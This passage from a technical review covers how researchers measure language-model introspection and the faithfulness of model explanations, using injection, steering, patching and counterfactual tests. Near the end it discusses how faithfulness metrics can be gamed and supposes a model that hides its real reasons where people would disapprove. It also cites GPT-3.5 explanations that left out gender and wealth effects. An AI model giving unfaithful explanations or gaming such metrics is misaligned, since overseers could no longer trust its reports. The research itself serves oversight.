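Fine-tuning is one way to introduce such a difference. In a 2025 experiment, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, using randomly chosen weights for features such as the price or size of a home. The training data never stated the weights. When asked, the models reported weights that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their choices. The original models' guesses correlated with those same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so the fine-tuned models could not have relied on common sense alone. Singh and colleagues describe this as the most carefully controlled positive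 result in the field. The fine-tuned models may still have been recalling a stored fact, as in Morris and Plunkett's example of the risk-seeking model.

Researchers can also set an activation while the model runs. Tang and colleagues found that models trained to report natural activations often relied on other signals that accompany them. To prevent this, the team added training examples that replaced the activation with a random value and required the model to report it. Since the random value did not depend on the text, the model had to use the activation itself. This greatly improved reports of replaced values. It also improved reports of natural ones, especially on text unlike the training data.

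Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, applied the idea to models without such training. The study takes a question from an existing benchmark, alters one part of the model's computation, such as the residual stream at layer 16, and asks the model whether anything changed. It compares the answers with three controls:

- Sham runs use the same text and questions but change nothing, so a model that always reports a change gains no credit.
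- Random perturbations are meant to disturb the output as much as the targeted change does, so a model gains no credit for noticing a general disturbance.
- A text-only observer is an unaltered copy of the model that sees only the visible text.

None of the eight models (0.5 to 15 billion parameters) distinguished the altered runs from the sham runs. In the largest set of tests, with 11,216 pairs from two models, the area under the ROC curve was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Qwen2.5-7B's answers were almost always that nothing had changed, while Mistral-7B's were nearly always that something had. Mistral-7B would therefore have had a very high raw detection rate, even though it did not distinguish the altered runs from the sham runs.

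The information was present in the activations. A linear classifier detected the change with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, and made no errors on 48 test cases when it read later layers. Models can also learn to report the change. After fine-tuning on 400 random directions, a copy of Qwen correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs with new directions. The null result is therefore not due to a missing signal or an insensitive test.

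Qwen's confidence showed a difference that its collapsed answers hid, as with the written digits in the ten-turn example. Its average confidence in "no change" was 0.620 when something had changed and 0.858 when nothing had, and this confidence separated the two kinds of run with an area under the ROC curve of 0.647. The text was the same in both kinds of run, so it cannot explain the difference. However, 0.647 was the highest of eight estimates, with no correction for choosing it, and a general disturbance might lower confidence without the model detecting anything about its source.

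Ferrara carried out the other two controls only partly. The random perturbation changed the output by the right amount in Qwen but by about 40% too much in Mistral, and in the other six models Ferrara matched it only to a standard size. The text-only observer was the weakest of the three Ferrara had planned, and in the main tests it received only the benchmark question. These gaps would matter a lot for a positive result, but they matter less here because the reports did no better than the sham runs.

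The precision of the 0.5007 figure is less secure. Ferrara's equivalence test puts the true value below 0.5015, but the calculation drops the many answers that were unreadable. Counting them as reports of no change moved d′, another measure of discrimination for which zero is chance, from 0.004 to −0.122. Neither d′ value suggests that the models could detect the changes, but the choice of scoring rule affects the result more than sampling error does.

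Most of the alterations were also arbitrary disturbances that a model has no ordinary words for. A follow-up, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), injected pain, a state with a more familiar meaning. The state changed the models' behaviour, and a probe could still detect it where the answer was formed. But without special training, the models reported it no more often than in matched controls, except in one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher.

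## Causal-effect measures

Researchers who change a model's internal state while keeping the text the same have to choose what to change, how much to change it, and what unit to report the result in.

### Steering effects and dose–response slopes

The simplest causal measure compares two runs on the same conversation. In one run the researcher adds αv to the activations, and in the other subtracts it. The steering effect is the difference in expected rating,

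effect = E[R | h + αv] − E[R | h − αv],

averaged over conversations and expressed in rating points. Steering in both directions has an advantage over comparing one steered run with an unsteered one. If a push of this size lowers the rating by a point whatever its sign, the drop cancels out.

A dose–response slope uses several strengths. The researcher plots the rating against α and fits a line, whose slope b is the change in rating per unit of α. Because v has length one, adding αv raises the probe score at that layer by exactly α:

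v · (h + αv) = v · h + α.

The steering slope therefore has the same unit as the slope from an ordinary regression of the rating on the probe score, so the two can be compared. In the ten-turn example, the regression slope is 0.10 points per unit. If the steering slope were also 0.10, the whole association could be causal. If it were 0.02, most of the association would have to come from something else, such as wording that affects both the score and the rating.

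Reducing a model's rating to a whole number can hide a steering effect. Suppose the expected rating at turn 7 is 7.2, steering moves it by 0.10 points per unit, and the model writes the nearest whole number. Two units of steering would change the expected rating by 0.20 points, but the model would still write 7.

| α | Expected rating at −α and +α | Effect | Written digit at −α and +α | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
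| 1 | 7.1 and 7.3 | 0.2 | 7 and 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.0 and 7.4 | 0.4 | 7 and 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 6.8 and 7.6 | 0.8 | 7 and 8 | 1 |
| 8 | 6.4 and 8.0 | 1.6 | 6 and 8 | 2 |

The written digit does not change until the expected rating crosses 7.5 or 6.5, and then it overstates the effect. If the expected ratings were spread evenly between whole numbers, these errors would cancel over many conversations. But when the output has collapsed, most conversations are far from a threshold, so the average effect on the digit can be zero at a dose that moves every expected rating.

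### Steering mood ratings

In the rewritten version of their study, Martorell and Bianchi steered each model along the probe direction for the concept it was rating, from the conversation through the question to the start of the answer, at all ten turns of 40 conversations. The rating moved significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and concept, and in the opposite direction in two. Averaged over the eight models, the effect was 2.1 points for wellbeing and 0.9 to 1.0 points for the other three concepts.

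The effects behind these averages vary widely. Steering moved the wellbeing rating by 5.3 points in Llama 1B but by only 0.04 in Gemma 4B, and it moved Gemma 1B's impulsivity rating by 4.6 points in the wrong direction. The sizes are hard to compare because the researchers set the steering strength separately for each model and concept, choosing values between 2 and 2,000 that kept the text well formed. In Gemma 1B, only 48% of the steered answers about focus began with a digit, so the 0.9-point effect there is partly based on ratings that the model would not have given.

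Any large push might change a rating, so Martorell and Bianchi repeated the test in two models with 20 random directions of the same length as the probe direction.

| Model and concept | Effect of probe direction | Largest effect of a random direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3B, wellbeing | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3B, interest | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3B, focus | 2.77 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3B, impulsivity | 1.53 | 1.27 |
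| Llama 1B, wellbeing | 5.17 | 2.61 |
| Llama 1B, interest | 0.70 | 3.83 |
| Llama 1B, focus | −0.03 | 3.96 |
| Llama 1B, impulsivity | 1.28 | 2.81 |

The probe direction had a larger effect than all 20 random directions in four of the eight cases. Yet seven of the eight are among the 25 effects that were significant in the ordinary test, which is only a test of whether an effect differs from zero. In Llama 1B, a random direction could move a rating by almost four points. The other six models were not tested with random directions, so some of their effects might also fail that comparison.

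### Why a causal effect can coexist with weak tracking

Steering moved most ratings, but the same ratings had only a weak association with the probe score before the question. These findings are compatible. Suppose the rating is bS plus other influences that are independent of S. The share of the rating's natural variance that comes from the state is then

b² · Var(S) / Var(R).

Steering can produce a large effect even when the slope b is small, because it moves the score S much further than ordinary conversations do. For example, suppose steering moves the score by 20 standard deviations in total and the rating by 2 points. The slope is then 0.1 points per standard deviation. If the rating's standard deviation is 0.7 points, the state accounts for 0.1²/0.7², or 2%, of the rating's variance, and the correlation is only 0.14.

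In Llama 3B, steering the response that came before the question shifted that response's probe score by 9 to 16 times the score's normal standard deviation. If the effect levels off at high doses, the slope within the normal range could be steeper than an experiment using only large doses suggests, so small doses are worth testing too.

Timing also matters. As noted earlier, steering Llama 3B moved the rating mainly when Martorell and Bianchi applied it from the question onwards. The effects in rating points were:

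| Concept | Whole text | Before the question only | From the question onwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wellbeing | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

Focus is a partial exception, but steering only the last response changed no rating by more than 0.05 points. The experiment is therefore evidence that the model uses these directions while it answers, but it provides little evidence that the rating reflects the earlier state.

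Some models can use earlier activations in other tasks. Lindsey prefilled Claude's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude models typically said it was an accident. When Lindsey injected a vector for the word into the activations before that reply, Claude Opus 4.1 more often said the word was intentional. Injecting the vector during the later question did not have a similar effect, so the answer must have depended partly on activations from before the question.

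### Three assumptions behind steering

A researcher who treats a steering effect as evidence about a particular state assumes that the direction isolates that state. If two directions of length one have a cosine of c, adding α along one raises the score on the other by cα. In Martorell and Bianchi's study, the cosine between the wellbeing and interest directions was 0.23 to 0.54, depending on the model, so steering towards "happy" also raised the interest score by roughly a quarter to a half of α. Martorell and Bianchi steered only along the direction of the concept being rated, so their results do not show whether the wellbeing direction affects the wellbeing rating more than it affects the other ratings. A study could test this by steering along each direction in turn and recording all four ratings.

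The dose also has to stay within the range of normal activations. A displacement of 16 standard deviations may put the network in a state that no conversation would produce, and its response there may have little to do with how it normally works. Lindsey warns that injection places models in an unnatural setting. Reporting each dose in standard deviations of the natural score would at least show readers when it falls outside the normal range.

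Finally, the measured effect must exclude any general push towards certain answer tokens. An added vector stays in the residual stream and can reach the output layer, where it might favour high digits or the word "yes" whatever the question. Repeating the question with a reversed scale, on which 0 means happiest, would separate this push from the effect of the state. Suppose steering raises the rating by 2 points on the normal scale and lowers it by 1 point on the reversed one. If the two influences are additive, the state accounts for (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 points and the push towards high digits for (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Martorell and Bianchi used a single wording and scale for each concept, so the size of this push in their results is unknown.

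### Patching, interchange and mediation

Activation patching replaces activations with values from another run instead of adding a chosen vector:

1. Run the model under two conditions and save the activations from both.
2. Repeat the first run, but replace one component's activation with its value from the second.
3. Measure how far the output moves towards that of the second run.

Researchers report a causal effect as a change in the expected rating, in accuracy, in the probability of an answer, or in the logit difference between two answers, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The choice matters most when the model is nearly certain of one answer, because the logit difference is then more sensitive than the probability. With two possible answers, raising the probability of one from 98% to 99% increases the logit difference by about 0.7, as much as raising it from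 50% to 67%.

An interchange test adds a specific prediction. If the score along v determines the rating, then giving one conversation the score of another should also give it the other's rating. The researcher replaces h₁ with

h₁ + (v · h₂ − v · h₁)v

and reports the proportion of pairs in which the model gives the predicted rating. The resulting score is always one that occurred naturally, which avoids the most extreme doses. But the proportion is misleading for a collapsed output. The ten-turn example has 90 ordered pairs of different turns, and in 72 of them both written digits are 7. A model that was completely unaffected by the swap would still score 80%. The test should use only pairs with different ratings, or compare expected ratings.

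Mediation analysis measures how much of the text's influence on the rating passes through the state. Let R(X, S) be the rating when the text is X and the researcher sets the state to S. For a neutral conversation (X₀, S₀) and a cheerful one (X₁, S₁),

total effect = R(X₁, S₁) − R(X₀, S₀)

indirect effect = R(X₀, S₁) − R(X₀, S₀)

direct effect = R(X₁, S₀) − R(X₀, S₀).

Suppose the model rates its wellbeing 6.6 in the neutral conversation and 7.6 in the cheerful one. It gives 6.9 with the neutral text and the cheerful state, and 7.2 with the cheerful text and the neutral state. The total effect is 1.0, the indirect effect is 0.3 and the direct effect is 0.6. The last two need not add up to the total, because the state's influence can depend on the text.

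Steering shows that a state can change the rating, while the indirect effect measures how much the state changes the rating when the conversation changes. Kumaran and colleagues measured an effect of this kind by copying activations from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one. But they copied whole activation vectors, so the effect could have passed through anything the vectors contained.

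### Concept injection and its prompt-only control

When the report is a yes or a no, the causal effect is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. The hit rate is the proportion of altered runs in which the model reports a change, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of unaltered runs in which it does.

Lindsey measured both rates using 50 randomly chosen words. To make each vector, Lindsey recorded the model's activations for "Tell me about" followed by the word and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey told the model in the prompt that a researcher might inject thoughts. A trial counted as a hit if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept and then identified the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1's 20% success rate, mentioned earlier, is this hit rate. Claude models in public use gave no false alarms in 100 trials without injection. That result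 is reasonably compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3%, which is still far below 20%. The 20% is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the injection layer and strength that worked best.

Lindsey also tested whether the vectors biased the model toward answering "yes". Injecting them during unrelated questions that the model normally answered "no" did not increase the number of "yes" answers. Random vectors had to be injected at a much higher strength to have any effect, and at that strength the model detected them in 9 of 100 trials.

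The effect would have seemed far stronger if affirmative answers had counted without the model having to name the concept. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the rate of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model was aware of what had been injected.

Singh and colleagues object that the design cannot distinguish "my activations were altered" from "something is unusual", since both are true in exactly the same trials. They added a condition that alters the prompt instead of the activations. The prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept.

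Singh and colleagues could not repeat the test on Lindsey's Claude models, so they used the open models Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B. Both reproduced the original pattern, with few false alarms and a substantial hit rate. But when the only possible answers were "injection" and "no injection", the models also often answered "injection" on trials in which only the prompt had been changed. This mistake alone is not very damaging, because they had no accurate way to describe a strange prompt. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third answer for changes to the text. Llama still performed near chance and mostly answered "injection", while Qwen had a strong bias toward answering that nothing had happened.

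The results show that a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate do not establish that a model recognises interventions as such. Singh and colleagues point out that even a rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activation vector became too long could detect injections reliably. They conclude only that this test cannot demonstrate introspection, not that the models lack it.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, argue that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection. They adopt Lindsey's definition, which a report that something has changed inside the network can meet. The disagreement is mostly about how much the word "introspection" should require. Singh and colleagues' objection is more relevant to a claim that the model reports on a specific state, because a mechanism that responds to any irregularity does not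 identify the state.

### The components behind an injection report

To find out how models produce such reports, Zou and colleagues designed a task in which the model must both detect an injected concept and locate it. The prompt lists ten labelled words. The researchers inject a concept vector at one of them or at none, and the model must answer with that word's label or "none". They score the first token of the answer, so the model can't infer the answer from text it has already written.

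Averaged over six kinds of label, the models located 44% to 66% of the injections, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. They correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of the unaltered runs. Some individual results were poor. For example, with the digits 0 to 9 in shuffled order, Llama-3.1-8B reported a position in 87% of the runs with no injection. The researchers used only the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so the hit rates would probably be lower for other concepts.

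Zou and colleagues then patched individual attention heads, the components that carry information from one token position to another. They found two groups:

- *Gate heads* influence whether the model reports a position at all. The researchers selected 32 of them, about 3% to 4% of each model's heads. Copying their outputs from an injected run into an unaltered one made position reports more common, and copying in the other direction suppressed them.
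- *Router heads* influence which position the model reports. There were only one or two in each model, all in a later layer.

An interchange test supports this division. The researchers took an unaltered run and copied in gate outputs from a run with an injection at one position and router outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router run's injection position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate run's in only 3% to 5%. When the gate heads had their unaltered outputs, router outputs from an injected run did not fully restore position reports. A model can therefore contain usable information about an injection and still answer "none".

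The study also shows why equal doses need not have equal effects. Each head matches a query at the current position against keys at earlier ones. Concepts that the models located well changed the keys only 8% to 22% more than other concepts did, but the gate heads' queries picked up those changes 20% to 80% more strongly. A weak report may therefore mean that the heads read the change poorly, even if the change was large.

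Locating an injection may also be easier than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a vector into the activations of OLMo 3 32B at one of nine sentences. The vector was four times as long as a typical activation, and the model's training checkpoints are public. Early in training, a linear classifier could identify the sentence from the activations with 98.3% accuracy, while the model's answers were at chance. By the end of pretraining, the classifier reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

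Even in networks with random weights, a classifier could identify the altered sentence well above chance. An injection this strong is easy to detect, so a model's success at reporting it does not suggest that the model could report subtler parts of its computation. Failure is not conclusive either, because accuracy can depend on which layer receives the injection. The fully pretrained model's accuracy dropped from 89.6% to 37.7% when Rubin and colleagues moved the injection from layer 0 to layer 6.

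### A shared cause for behaviour and report

Injection experiments test reports about states that researchers have imposed. To test reports about a model's ordinary behaviour, researchers have to check whether the behaviour and the report have the same cause. Otherwise the model might be repeating a stored fact about itself, as Morris and Plunkett warned.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, adapted Plunkett and colleagues' experiment on choices for imaginary people to Qwen3-32B. At an early checkpoint, the model chose well, but its reported preferences correlated at only 0.25 with those behind its choices. At a later checkpoint, the correlation was 0.83. For each of 32 new people, the researchers then added a small set of trainable weights to each checkpoint to teach it that person's preferences.

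Atkinson and colleagues used attribution patching, which estimates the effects of many patches at once. It multiplies the change in each component's output by the gradient, the rate at which the model's answer changes with that output, so each component doesn't have to be replaced in a separate run. They computed these estimates for both choosing and reporting. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of estimates was 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others.

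Attribution scores are approximations, so the researchers also intervened directly. They switched on only the added weight matrices that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the effect on the other task returned. The models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share of the effect.

This is good evidence that choices and reports share more mechanisms in the accurate group. But the two groups' scores overlap, so the method cannot establish whether an individual model's report is grounded. All the accurate models were also built on the later checkpoint, so some of the difference between the groups could come from longer training.

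### Flexible mappings and interchange tests

An interchange test needs a mapping that specifies which part of the activations represents the variable. With a probe, the mapping is a single direction. A more flexible test trains a neural network to convert the activations into new coordinates, swaps the coordinate that is supposed to represent the variable, and converts the result back into activations.

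*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that this flexibility can make the test trivial. Sufficiently complex mappings scored almost perfectly on every model examined, including models that could not do the task. A successful interchange could therefore reflect what the mapping learned rather than how the model works.

One reply is to allow only linear mappings. In the same study, these approached a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their success rose roughly in proportion to the model's performance. This restriction makes the test informative again, but only if the model represents the variable linearly. Otherwise, a linear mapping may miss a variable that the model uses.

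*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* itself suggests another reply, which is to require that the mapping generalise to data it was not fitted on. A mapping that has memorised its training examples should fail this test. Fitting the same kind of mapping to an untrained network would be a further check, much as control tasks are for probes.

The objection has less force against steering with a direction fixed in advance. Martorell and Bianchi computed their directions without using the ratings, so they could not have fitted the directions to produce the effect. The objection applies more to the gate heads, because Zou and colleagues trained the selection to change the model's answers. They selected the heads using only the digits 0 to 9, in order, as labels, then tested them on new concepts and new words. The same heads still changed the reports when the labels were letters, number words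 or shuffled digits, which would be unlikely if the selection had only fitted its training examples.

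## Measures adopted for written explanations

The reports in the previous sections were digits, labels, or a yes or no. An explanation is free text, so researchers have to turn it into a number before they can correlate it with anything. Most have done this by checking whether the explanation mentions a particular part of the input, then comparing the mentions with how much that part changed the model's answer. A faithful explanation should mention the parts that affected the answer and leave out those that didn't.

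This comparison works both for explanations that a model writes after its answer and for reasoning that it writes before. Other tests address the separate question of whether the answer depends on that reasoning.

### The counterfactual test

Nobody knows in advance which words a network relied on. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, avoided this problem by adding a word and observing its effect. Their counterfactual test works as follows:

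1. Record the model's answer to a question.
2. Insert a word or short phrase into the question and ask again.
3. If the answer changes, check whether the new explanation mentions the insertion. If it doesn't, count the explanation as unfaithful.
4. If the answer stays the same, draw no conclusion.

One example comes from e-SNLI, a dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the second is "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral". Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed its answer to "contradiction", but it explained that a man is not a tall person and didn't mention "blue".

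Atanasova and colleagues tested four versions of T5-base, a small language model, on three datasets. They inserted either random adjectives and adverbs or phrases from a second network trained to change the answer. Together, the two kinds of insertion exposed an unfaithful explanation for 31% to 59% of the questions, depending on the dataset and version. A question counted if any of several insertions succeeded, so trying more insertions would raise the figure. Atanasova and colleagues warn that the figure is not an overall estimate of unfaithfulness. They also say that an insertion might change an answer indirectly, by making the model rely on other words, but they expect this to be rare.

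*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adapts the test to models that process images. Its score is one minus the share of all examples in which the answer changed and the explanation failed to mention why. Because the denominator includes examples whose answers stayed the same, the score is at least 0.98 if only 2% of answers change, even if no explanation mentions why. The study therefore also reports how often explanations mention the change in the examples where the answer changed.

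### Correlating mentions with impact

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) identifies two flaws in the counterfactual test. A model that repeats the whole question as its explanation gets a perfect score, because the explanation always includes the inserted word. The test also treats an insertion's impact as all or nothing. An insertion that raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can count as a change, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% does not.

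Their correlational counterfactual test addresses both flaws. It measures the impact of an insertion by the total variation distance between the model's answer probabilities before it (P) and after it (Q):

TVD = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. With two possible answers, the shift from 49% to 51% has a TVD of 0.02, and the shift from 1% to 49% has a TVD of 0.48.

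The score is the Pearson correlation between TVD and a variable that is 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 if it doesn't. This is a point-biserial correlation, which simplifies to

r = (M₁ − M₀)/SD × √[p(1 − p)].

M₁ is the average TVD of the insertions that the explanations mention, M₀ is the average for the rest, SD is the standard deviation of all the TVDs, and p is the share of insertions mentioned. Suppose explanations mention 20% of the insertions, with an average TVD of 0.30 for those and 0.10 for the others, and a standard deviation of 0.20. The correlation is then (0.30 − 0.10)/0.20 × √(0.20 × 0.80) = 0.40. A model that repeats every question mentions every insertion, so it has no M₀ and gets no credit.

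The two tests gave sharply conflicting results for Llama 2 70B, an open model. The next table shows its results when it answered before explaining. ECQA has commonsense questions with five options, and ComVE asks the model to identify which of two sentences violates common sense.

| Dataset | Answer-changing insertions left out of the explanation | Correlation of mention and TVD |
| --- | --- | --- |
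| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The ECQA explanations were the most faithful by the counterfactual test, but they were the least faithful by the correlational test because they repeated large parts of the question and mentioned unimportant insertions nearly as often as important ones. Siegel and colleagues prompted the model with 20 examples of human-written explanations, and those in ECQA are long, so some of the contrast comes from the style of the examples.

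Like other correlations with a yes/no variable, this correlation usually has a maximum below 1. It is highest when explanations mention exactly the insertions whose TVD exceeds some threshold. If the TVDs were normally distributed, the maximum would be 0.80 for explanations that mention half of the insertions and 0.47 for those that mention 5%. The maximum is closer to 1 if most TVDs are near 0 and the rest are near 1.

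### The phi coefficient

The correlational test requires the probability of every answer, which many proprietary models don't provide. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) proposed replacing the TVD with a yes/no variable for whether the model's top answer changed, which makes the score a phi coefficient. They computed the old and new scores for 75 models from 13 families, trying 20,000 insertions on each of the same three datasets.

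Across all combinations of model, dataset and prompt, phi predicted the earlier correlation with an R² of 0.92, compared with 0.09 for the score on the original counterfactual test.

Measuring shifts in answer probabilities adds little to recording whether the answer changed, because intermediate shifts are rare. Most insertions barely changed the probabilities, and those that changed the answer often shifted nearly all the probability to the new one. For example, given a description of a man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, Qwen2.5-72B assigned 99.8% probability to the answer that this left open whether he was outdoors. Describing the building as "greyish" raised the probability of the answer that he was outdoors to 93.8%, a total variation distance (TVD) of 0.94. The model's explanation didn't mention the word.

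The R² of 0.92 is good evidence that phi can replace the earlier score in comparisons like these, but it is not independent evidence that either measures faithfulness, because both use the same mentions and insertions.

### How rare effects change the score

Call an insertion impactful if it changes the top answer. The true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of impactful insertions that the explanations mention, and this is also the score on the counterfactual test. The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of the other insertions that they mention. If k is the ratio of impactful insertions to the others, then

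phi = √k · (TPR − FPR) / √[(k·TPR + FPR) · (k(1 − TPR) + 1 − FPR)].

With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, phi is 0.60 when k = 1. When k = 0.05, it is

0.224 × 0.6 / √(0.24 × 0.81) = 0.30.

The same explanations get half the score because mentions have become less informative. Of 1,050 insertions, 50 are impactful and 1,000 are not. The explanations mention 40 of the 50 and 200 of the 1,000, so only one mention in six refers to an insertion that changed the answer.

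Rare effects can also reverse a ranking. The next table adds an invented set of shorter explanations, which mention fewer insertions of both kinds.

| Explanations | TPR | FPR | phi at k = 1 | phi at k = 0.05 | phi at k = 0.014 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Short | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The last column is realistic, since only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer on ComVE. When Siegel and colleagues asked this model for concise explanations, both phi and the earlier correlation rose. The gain might come from the rarity of impactful insertions, but a researcher could easily conclude that brevity makes a model more faithful.

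The value of k depends mainly on which insertions the researcher chooses, but also on how easily a model's answers change. If two models have the same TPR and FPR, the one with the more stable answers will usually have a lower phi.

### F-AUROC

The 2025 study proposes a third measure, F-AUROC, to remove this dependence on k. The researcher asks for explanations of several lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plots one point for each length, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. The score is the area of the smallest convex shape that contains these points and the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and it ranges from 0.5 to 1.

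TPR is calculated only over the impactful insertions and FPR over the others, so adding more insertions of either kind makes one of the rates more precise but doesn't systematically change it. For the long and short explanations in the table above, the area is 0.84 whatever the value of k. F-AUROC also rewards a model for being able to produce both long and short explanations, whereas phi has to be calculated separately for each length.

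F-AUROC still needs enough impactful insertions to estimate the TPR. On ComVE, only 280 of 20,000 insertions (1.4%) were impactful. Noise can raise the area but can't push it below 0.5, so F-AUROC, like isotonic R², is too high on average when there is no relation. This bias should be small with 280 impactful insertions, but it could be large in a study with only a few dozen.

### When a model can game a metric

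The strategy of repeating the question led Siegel and colleagues to a general definition. A metric is α-gameable if some model can reach an expected score of at least α, even with unlimited data, although its mentions are statistically independent of the impact of the insertions. Such a model's explanations carry no information about which insertions mattered. In their 2025 paper, Siegel and colleagues prove four results:

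- The counterfactual test is 1-gameable. A model that answers at random and repeats the question as its explanation gets a perfect score.
- The correlational test is at most 0-gameable, because the covariance of independent variables is zero.
- The phi version is at most 0-gameable for the same reason.
- F-AUROC is at most 0.5-gameable. Independence makes the TPR equal to the FPR, so every point lies on the diagonal, and the area under the diagonal is 0.5. This is the lowest possible score, so no stronger result is possible.

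These theorems rule out one kind of gaming, in which the explanation contains no information about impact. A model could still score well by listing the influential words without explaining how they mattered. The test only searches the explanation for the word, so an explanation that calls a word irrelevant still counts as mentioning it. Siegel and colleagues warn that a model trained for both such metrics and human approval might learn to explain itself faithfully except where people would disapprove of its real reasons.

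Single insertions can also miss reasons the model relies on. If a question already contains enough evidence for an answer, adding equally good evidence hardly changes the probabilities. An explanation that cites the added evidence then counts as a false positive, although the model may rely on both the original and the added evidence.

### From words to concepts

An employer using a model to compare job candidates would care more about whether gender affected its choice than whether a random adjective did. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 two candidates for a nursing job, a man and a woman, and it preferred the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it preferred the woman, who was now the other candidate, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

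To measure such discrepancies, Matton and colleagues have a second language model list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They sample 50 responses to each version. Repeated sampling partly answers an objection in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that a single run is weak evidence about faithfulness because a model's output varies. They then calculate two numbers for each concept.

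The causal concept effect is the average, over the changed versions, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Σ P′(y) log [P′(y)/P(y)],

where P and P′ are the answer probabilities before and after the change. Like TVD, it is zero if nothing changes, but it has no upper limit. The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations, across the original and changed versions, that present the concept as a reason for the answer. Causal concept faithfulness is the Pearson correlation between these two numbers over the concepts in a question.

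A question often has only a few concepts, which makes this correlation very unstable. With three concepts and unrelated, normally distributed effects, the correlation would be above 0.9 or below −0.9 in 29% of cases. Matton and colleagues therefore use a hierarchical regression. They standardise both numbers within each question, so that the slope of one on the other equals their correlation. They assume that the slopes of different questions come from a common distribution and estimate them together, which pulls extreme slopes towards the average. The mean of the common distribution is the score for the whole dataset. They use a similar model to pool information about the concept effects themselves, because estimates of a divergence are noisy even with 50 samples.

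One of their questions describes a rich man double-checking an oven temperature and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, then asks who is generally incompetent, with "undetermined" as an option. Each table cell gives the causal effect followed by the explanation-implied effect.

| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the men were doing | 0.37 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 0.55 |
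| What they had signed up for | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 / 0.02 | 0.64 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.10 |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

For GPT-4o, the ordinary correlation of the three pairs is −0.50, and the hierarchical estimate of −0.34 is closer to the dataset average. For Claude, all three causal effects round to 0.03, so there is almost no variation for the explanations to track. A single coefficient is therefore not very informative, as with constant ratings, and Claude's score of 0.45 has a 90% credible interval from −0.18 to 1.00.

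GPT-3.5 has a high score although its explanations almost never mention wealth, which had a large effect. A correlation depends on the relative pattern across concepts, so it can stay high despite a serious omission if the other concepts fit. The numbers for each concept are more useful for finding what an explanation leaves out.

Matton and colleagues found two such patterns on this social bias task. Both GPT models almost always answered "undetermined" and cited the question's ambiguity. But when the researchers removed the men's wealth, both models often chose the man asking for help. Mentioning a social group apparently triggered a safety habit that the explanations left out. The explanations also left out a bias. When the researchers swapped the men's wealth, GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now rich.

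The scores for whole datasets were less conclusive:

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest model has the highest score on both tasks, but the intervals overlap heavily because each dataset has only 30 questions. The method also depends on the second model's edits, which sometimes contain errors. If two concepts often occur together, removing one may have no effect because the other still indicates it.

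### What a match with behaviour leaves open

These measures compare what an explanation mentions with how the model's answers change when the input changes. A high score therefore shows that explanations covary with the model's behaviour. The measures do not use activations, so a researcher can compute them without access to the model's internals.

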